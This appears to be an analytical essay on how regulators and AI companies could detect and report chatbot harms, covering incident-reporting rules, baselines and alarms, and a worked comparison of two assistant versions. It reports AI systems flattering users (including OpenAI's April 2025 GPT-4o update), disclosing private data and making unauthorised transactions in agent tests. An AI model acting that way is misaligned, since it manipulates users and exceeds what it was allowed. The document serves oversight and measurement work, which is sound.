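Each year from January 2027, the state must publish a summary of the reported incidents and review some of the law's definitions. The review must cover which models and developers the law applies to, but need not cover what counts as an incident.

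### How financial law combines small incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines the "major" incidents that firms must report. The incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or meet at least two of several thresholds. These include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10 per cent of all clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and costs above €100,000.

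Firms must also check every month for recurring incidents. They treat smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occurred within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the tests.

Suppose a faulty update stops a large bank's payments for an hour in March and again in May. Each failure affects 60,000 clients, fewer than 10 per cent of the total, and costs €60,000. Neither is major because neither meets any of the thresholds. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000. These totals meet two thresholds, so the bank must report the failures. Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) reproduces the rule that the bank must give the information in aggregated form.

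If both failures in this example hit the same 60,000 people, the number of affected clients would arguably still be 60,000, and the pair would fall short of the threshold. DORA's rule groups events by cause, not by victim, so it is better at detecting a fault that spreads than harm that builds up in one person. An AI reviewer needs to group events both by cause and by victim.

The Commission's reason for the rule is that recurring incidents can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. That reason also applies to AI. An EU cybersecurity regulation has an almost identical test (Springlex, *Article 4 Recurring incidents*, 2024), so the rule isn't unique to banking.

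The table shows how each law would treat the two cases that Gomez and colleagues caught by grouping. DORA covers only financial firms, so its row shows the result if a regulator adopted its method for AI, with thresholds suited to these harms.

| Law | Sexual images without consent | Psychological harm to chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Possibly, as an infringement of fundamental rights | Only where an incident or malfunction led to death or serious harm |
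| SB-53 | No | No |
| DORA's method | Yes, if the missing safeguard counts as the root cause | Only if someone can identify a shared cause |

### Why event triggers fail for standing conditions

Even a good grouping rule works only if there are separate incidents to group. DORA measures an incident's duration from when it occurs until it is resolved, but a standing condition has no clear start or resolution. If a chatbot leaves a small share of its users slightly more isolated every week, for example, no one can identify the day this began, and it will continue as long as the chatbot is in use.

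A trigger that requires a severe event will therefore never fire. Suppose a regulator lowers the threshold, so that a company must report any week in which more than 1,000 users in at least two countries show signs of dependence. A company with 5,000 such users every week would send 52 nearly identical reports a year. The regulator would soon stop reading them and might miss the week when the number rose to 8,000.

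Gomez and colleagues found this problem in their own framework. A continuous harm spread around the world always meets the criteria for crossing borders. The framework escalated the psychological harm case, but could do so only after OpenAI published its estimate. That estimate describes how many users showed signs in a typical week, so its publication didn't mean anything had suddenly become worse.

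### A baseline, a tolerance and an alarm

Gomez and colleagues propose a remedy from banking. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so a single theft is no reason to call the regulator. According to Gomez and colleagues, financial firms compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to state the point at which a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

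For AI, they propose three steps. Developers and regulators first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "psychosis or mania" and Anthropic's "disempowerment" overlap but don't match. Developers then monitor these categories continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, somebody sets tolerances, so that a company would have to report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase, or the crossing of a fixed threshold for a particular harm.

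Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 7,000 of them (0.070 per cent) show signs of dependence in a normal week. If chance were the only source of variation, the weekly count would very rarely exceed about 7,250 (7,000 + 3 × √7,000). Real rates vary more because holidays, exams and news events affect many users at once, so the operator should measure the usual week-to-week variation. If its standard deviation is 0.004 percentage points, an alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline would go off at 0.082 per cent.

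The operator of a small service can't detect such a modest change. With 10,000 users, it would expect 7 cases a week, and chance alone could occasionally produce 14. It would have to wait longer or combine its data with other companies'. Gomez and colleagues similarly note that recorded AI incidents are still too few to give reliable baselines.

An alarm based on single weeks also misses a slow rise. Quality engineers deal with this by keeping a running total of the excess, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum):

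Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)

Here xₜ is the rate in week t, b is the baseline, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a chosen level. With b at 0.070, k at 0.004 and a level of 0.030, a steady rate of 0.080 adds 0.006 to S each week, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week, although no single week reaches 0.082. The max keeps good weeks from offsetting later bad ones.

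The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose the rate starts at 0.070 per cent and rises by 1 per cent of its value every week, and the operator compares each week with the average of the previous twelve. The current rate is then always about 7 per cent above the baseline, so an alarm set 0.012 percentage points above the baseline never sounds during the year, even though the rate rises by two thirds, to 0.117 per cent. With the baseline fixed at 0.070 per cent, the alarm would have sounded in the sixteenth week.

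An alarm justifies an investigation but doesn't prove harm. Anthropic's researchers found that severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and a tolerance might have required the company to report this. But the rate could have risen because the assistant changed, different people began using it, or users brought it more personal problems.

Such monitoring could fit into existing EU law in two places. The Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after release, and that guidance could include baselines and tolerances. For AI built into very large online platforms, regulators will start from the platforms' existing risk assessments, which don't depend on a single incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory, because developers hold nearly all the early evidence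 and have the least incentive to share it.

### Whether a baseline excuses existing harm

If 0.070 per cent becomes the baseline, 7,000 people in difficulty every week count as normal, and the company has to explain itself only when there are many more. The problem can be worse when companies are compared. Suppose chatbot A rises from 0.070 to 0.090 per cent while chatbot B stays at 0.140. Only A sets off an alarm, although B's rate is still more than 50 per cent higher. A company could also gain by having a high rate when the regulator first sets its baseline.

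This objection succeeds against a system that responds only to change. Gomez and colleagues nearly propose one when they describe the useful trigger as "not the presence of harm but an abnormal change". But their list of reportable events also includes fixed thresholds, and the Bank of England's tolerance, as they describe it, marks a level that is unacceptable no matter how long it has lasted.

A regulator can therefore set a baseline to detect change and a limit on acceptable harm. The baseline should come from the company's own history, but the limit should be the same for comparable systems, regardless of that history. If the limit were 0.100 per cent, B would have to act immediately even though nothing had changed. A's alarm would still prompt an investigation before A reached the limit. Harm below the limit should stay in the company's published total.

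The limit is hard to set because some users would be in distress even if they had never used the chatbot, so no system could meet a limit of zero on the observed rate. Until randomised trials show how much the chatbot adds to that rate, a provisional limit could at least require the worst systems to match the better ones, after adjusting for differences in who uses them.

A fixed limit also gives a company no reason to improve once its rate is below the limit. Critics of the American radiation proposal have the same worry about dose limits without ALARA. The regulator could lower the baseline whenever a company's rate falls, so that any return to the old rate would trigger the alarm. But a company that expected this might hold back an improvement to avoid a stricter standard. Lowering the limit for everyone on a schedule published in advance would keep pressure on companies to improve without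 penalising the one that improved first.

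## A worked example comparing two versions of an assistant

A company's assistant has 10 million weekly users, who have 200 million conversations with it each week. The company ran version A for one week and version B for the next, and must choose which to keep. A flattered users in 2 per cent of conversations and B in 1 per cent. Reviewers also checked a random sample of one million conversations from each week for disclosures of private data, and found none by A and three by B.

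All these numbers are invented to make the scoring methods disagree, but the flattery rates are plausible. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in a random sample of a million conversations, about 6 per cent of users wanted personal guidance, and a classifier found flattery in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations. That is about 0.5 per cent of all conversations, not counting any flattery in the other 94 per cent.

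### Three scores

If every flattering conversation counts equally and its effect doesn't fade within the week, the additive score is the number of flattering conversations. A has 4 million and B has 2 million, so B is twice as good by this score.

On breaches, B fails and A passes. Three disclosures in a million conversations imply about 600 in the whole week.

The company could also combine the two in a weighted sum, in which one disclosure counts as much as W flattering conversations:

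A = 4,000,000 + 0 × W

B = 2,000,000 + 600 × W

The versions tie when 600 × W is 2,000,000, so when W is about 3,333.

| Weight of one disclosure | Score of A | Score of B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 million | 2.6 million | B |
| 3,333 | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | Tie |
| 10,000 | 4.0 million | 8.0 million | A |

The weight sets how many flattering conversations count as much as one exposure of a person's private data. A company that uses 1,000 has decided that sparing users 1,001 flattering conversations is worth exposing one person's data. Somebody might defend that choice, but they should have to do so openly.

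The exchange rate is implicit in many formulas. Suppose the company sets weekly limits of 5 million flattering conversations and 1,000 disclosures, divides each count by its limit, and adds the results with equal weights. A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so A wins with the lower score. If the limit for disclosures were 2,000, B would score 0.7 and win. The weights are equal both times, but one disclosure counts as much as 5,000 flattering conversations under the first pair of limits and 2,500 under the second.

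The exchange rates in the Human Development Index are easier to judge in dollars. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. In the 2010 version of the index, the amount was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year would therefore have improved the country's score if it raised annual income per person by 52 cents. The index's annual reports had never explicitly discussed these exchange rates, and Ravallion suspects that its designers did not adequately consider which ones were acceptable.

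Even a carefully chosen weight may not settle the ranking, because the estimate of 600 a week rests on three conversations. Suppose a second reviewer finds that one of B's three disclosures was an invented record. The estimate falls to 400, and the weight at which A and B tie rises from 3,333 to 5,000. A company using a weight of 4,000 would then switch from A to B.

### Who receives the flattery

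B flatters less than A in total, but the totals don't show how the flattery is distributed among users. A's is spread evenly over all users, who average 0.4 flattering conversations a week. All of B's goes to 20,000 people, who get 100 flattering conversations each.

If the dose-response curve is a straight line, it makes no difference how the flattery is spread among users, and B does half as much harm as A. If harm begins at 50 flattering conversations a week, B harms 20,000 people and A harms none. Other thresholds give different results. The figures for A in this table are rough, and assume that each user has twenty conversations a week with a 2 per cent chance of flattery in each.

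| Flattering conversations a week at which harm begins | People harmed by A | People harmed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 million | 20,000 |
| 3 | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |

A is therefore better if harm begins anywhere from 4 to 100, and B is better if it begins at 3 or fewer. The company doesn't need to know the exact threshold, which nobody has measured.

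Some people receive a great deal of flattery from chatbots, so a hundred flattering conversations a week may be less extreme than it sounds. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or about 20,600 messages per person. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. If chatbots wrote about half of the messages, the average person received over 8,000 such replies. Because the participants were people who reported harm, their logs don't show how common such exposure is, or whether the flattery caused the harm.

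*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that a small group of heavy users accounts for most emotionally charged conversations with the chatbot, so averaging or sampling across the whole platform may miss any effect on them.

The company can detect this kind of concentration by publishing two rates side by side, the share of conversations affected and the share of users affected. A's flattery appears in 2 per cent of conversations and reaches about a third of users. B's appears in 1 per cent of conversations but reaches only 0.2 per cent of users, so those users must get a great deal of it. OpenAI has published similar pairs. It reported signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages. If those users sent an average number of messages, about one in five of their messages showed such signs.

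Reviewers can also find signs of repeated flattery in the audit sample if they can tell which conversations came from the same person. B's million conversations should include about 10,000 flattering ones from only 7,900 people. A's should include 20,000, nearly all from different people. Anthropic kept only one conversation per user, which reduced its sample from 1 million to about 639,000. This prevents heavy users from dominating the rate, but it also removes the repeats. In the invented example, a reviewer who drew one conversation from each user would find flattery in at most 0.2 per cent of B's conversations, and B would look ten times better than A instead of twice as good.

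Radiation experts add up everyone's individual doses to get a collective dose. In 2007, the International Commission on Radiological Protection said that planners may use this total to compare protective measures, but should not calculate cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses. It said this even though it assumes that, at low doses, risk rises in proportion to dose. By the same reasoning, the company may use A's 4 million to compare versions but shouldn't convert it into a number of people harmed.

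When individual doses differ enormously, the commission recommends dividing people into bands and reporting the number of people, average dose and uncertainty for each. HPA, the British health agency that reviewed this advice in 2009, objected that this is often impossible for members of the public, because much of their exposure comes through food and nobody knows who eats what. The objection applies less to an AI company, which usually knows which account held each conversation. But the company would need narrower bands, because the commission lets one band cover a hundredfold or even a thousandfold range, which could put A's average user and B's heaviest users in the same band.

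### Whether B really discloses more

Finding no disclosures in a million conversations doesn't rule out that A discloses as often as B. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per million, or about 600 disclosures a week, which is the estimate for B.

AI developers have begun to attach this kind of warning to their own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model never attacked either of two services that the testers had planted to tempt it. The company says this doesn't establish how the model would behave in real-world settings.

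The reviewers can also ask how often chance alone would produce a result of three to nil. Suppose both versions disclose data at the same rate. Because the two samples are the same size, each disclosure is equally likely to turn up in either one, as if someone had tossed a coin. All three would fall to B with a probability of

(1/2)³ = 1/8

This is a simple case of a test in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020). When the samples differ in size, the test replaces the coin's even odds with each sample's share of the total. If the reviewers had checked only 250,000 of A's conversations, B's sample would make up 80 per cent of the total, and all three disclosures would come from B about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) even if both versions had the same disclosure rate.

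One in eight is not the probability that the versions are equally safe. To estimate that, the reviewers would also need to judge how likely equal safety was before the audit. If B had a new feature that searches customer records, for instance, they would have good reason to suspect B from the start.

If one fault caused all three disclosures, though, they count as a single event, which would occur in B half the time by chance. So the reviewers should read the three conversations before they do any more statistics.

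They can then replay the conversations on A in a closed test, with the same requests and the same access to data. Anthropic tests for flattery in a similar way, by giving a new model part of a real conversation in which an older model flattered the user and checking whether the new one continues in the same way. If A also discloses the records, the fault is probably common to both versions. If A refuses every time over many attempts, the evidence that B is worse is much stronger than the original count of three to none.

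A larger audit would help too. If both versions had the same true rate and were tested on equal samples, five disclosures would all come from B only 1 time in 32. If B's true rate is 3 per million and A never discloses anything, checking 3 million conversations from each version would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least five disclosures. Less lopsided results need more events to provide equally strong evidence. In *exactci*, Fay (2026) compares 2 events in 17,877 with 10 in 20,000. Although the second rate is more than four times the first, equal rates would produce a difference at least that unusual about 4 per cent of the time.

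No audit of this size can show that A is safe enough. Suppose the company's risk budget allows one expected disclosure a week. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 600 million conversations, or three full weeks of use, and find no disclosures to show that A meets the budget. An audit of a million conversations can show that a version exceeds such a budget, but showing that a version meets it requires evidence about the safeguards themselves.

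### A one-page report

The European Medicines Agency has tested a useful model for reporting all this, an "effects table" that gives each benefit and each harm its own row, with results for the drug and the placebo and a column for uncertainties. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) includes an example for the cancer drug vandetanib. The median time before the disease got worse or the patient died rose from 19.3 months on the placebo to 30.5 on the drug, while severe diarrhoea rose from 2.0 per cent of patients to 10.8. The table has no total, and it includes a note that the main study was short for a drug that patients take for a long time.

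Assessors tried the table on nine drugs in 2013 and on average found it helpful for communication. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the table led to better decisions.

A report on the two versions could look like this:

| | Version A | Version B | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Additive score:** flattering conversations in the week | 4 million (2%) | 2 million (1%) | Whether training has reduced flattery overall |
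| **Breach record:** disclosures in 1 million conversations | None found | 3 found, cause not yet known | Whether a version may stay in service |
| **Heaviest users:** people with 50 or more flattering conversations | None | 20,000, with 100 each | Whether to change how the assistant treats these people |
| **Uncertainty:** disclosures in the whole week, 95% interval | 0 to 740 | 120 to 1,750 | Whether to investigate further before choosing |
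| **Uncertainty:** harm from flattery | Nobody knows where it begins | Nobody knows where it begins | Whether to pay for a trial |

A's upper limit is 740 here and not 600 because the table uses the same two-sided interval for both versions.

An overall rate may still be a convenient headline if the separate results appear below it. OpenAI reports its tests of AI agents in simulated workplaces this way. In tests without an extra policy on asking for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower overall rate of harmful outcomes than GPT-5.6 Luna (18.8 per cent against 19.7), but it did worse in four of the seven categories, including unauthorised transactions (38.0 per cent against 33.5). A customer who wants an agent to make purchases should look at that last rate first.

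Each row also needs someone with the authority to act on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users noticeably more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release, and later decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. A flattery score would have helped only if a bad result could have stopped the release. Similarly, if B had flattered users in 20 per cent of conversations, a clean breach record shouldn't have been enough to keep it in service.

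On the evidence so far, the company should go back to A and keep B out of service until engineers have found the cause of the three disclosures. It should also search the rest of B's conversations from that week for the other victims and tell them, since there may be hundreds.

Meanwhile, engineers can find out why B flatters so few people so heavily. One possible cause is its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI found had made flattery worse in some cases. If they can make B more neutral towards those 20,000 users and repair the leak, B will be the better version on flattery, however many flattering conversations it takes for harm to begin. If they can repair only the leak, the choice depends on whether harm is more likely to begin at three flattering conversations a week or at fifty. In that case, the company should run the trial before it brings B back.
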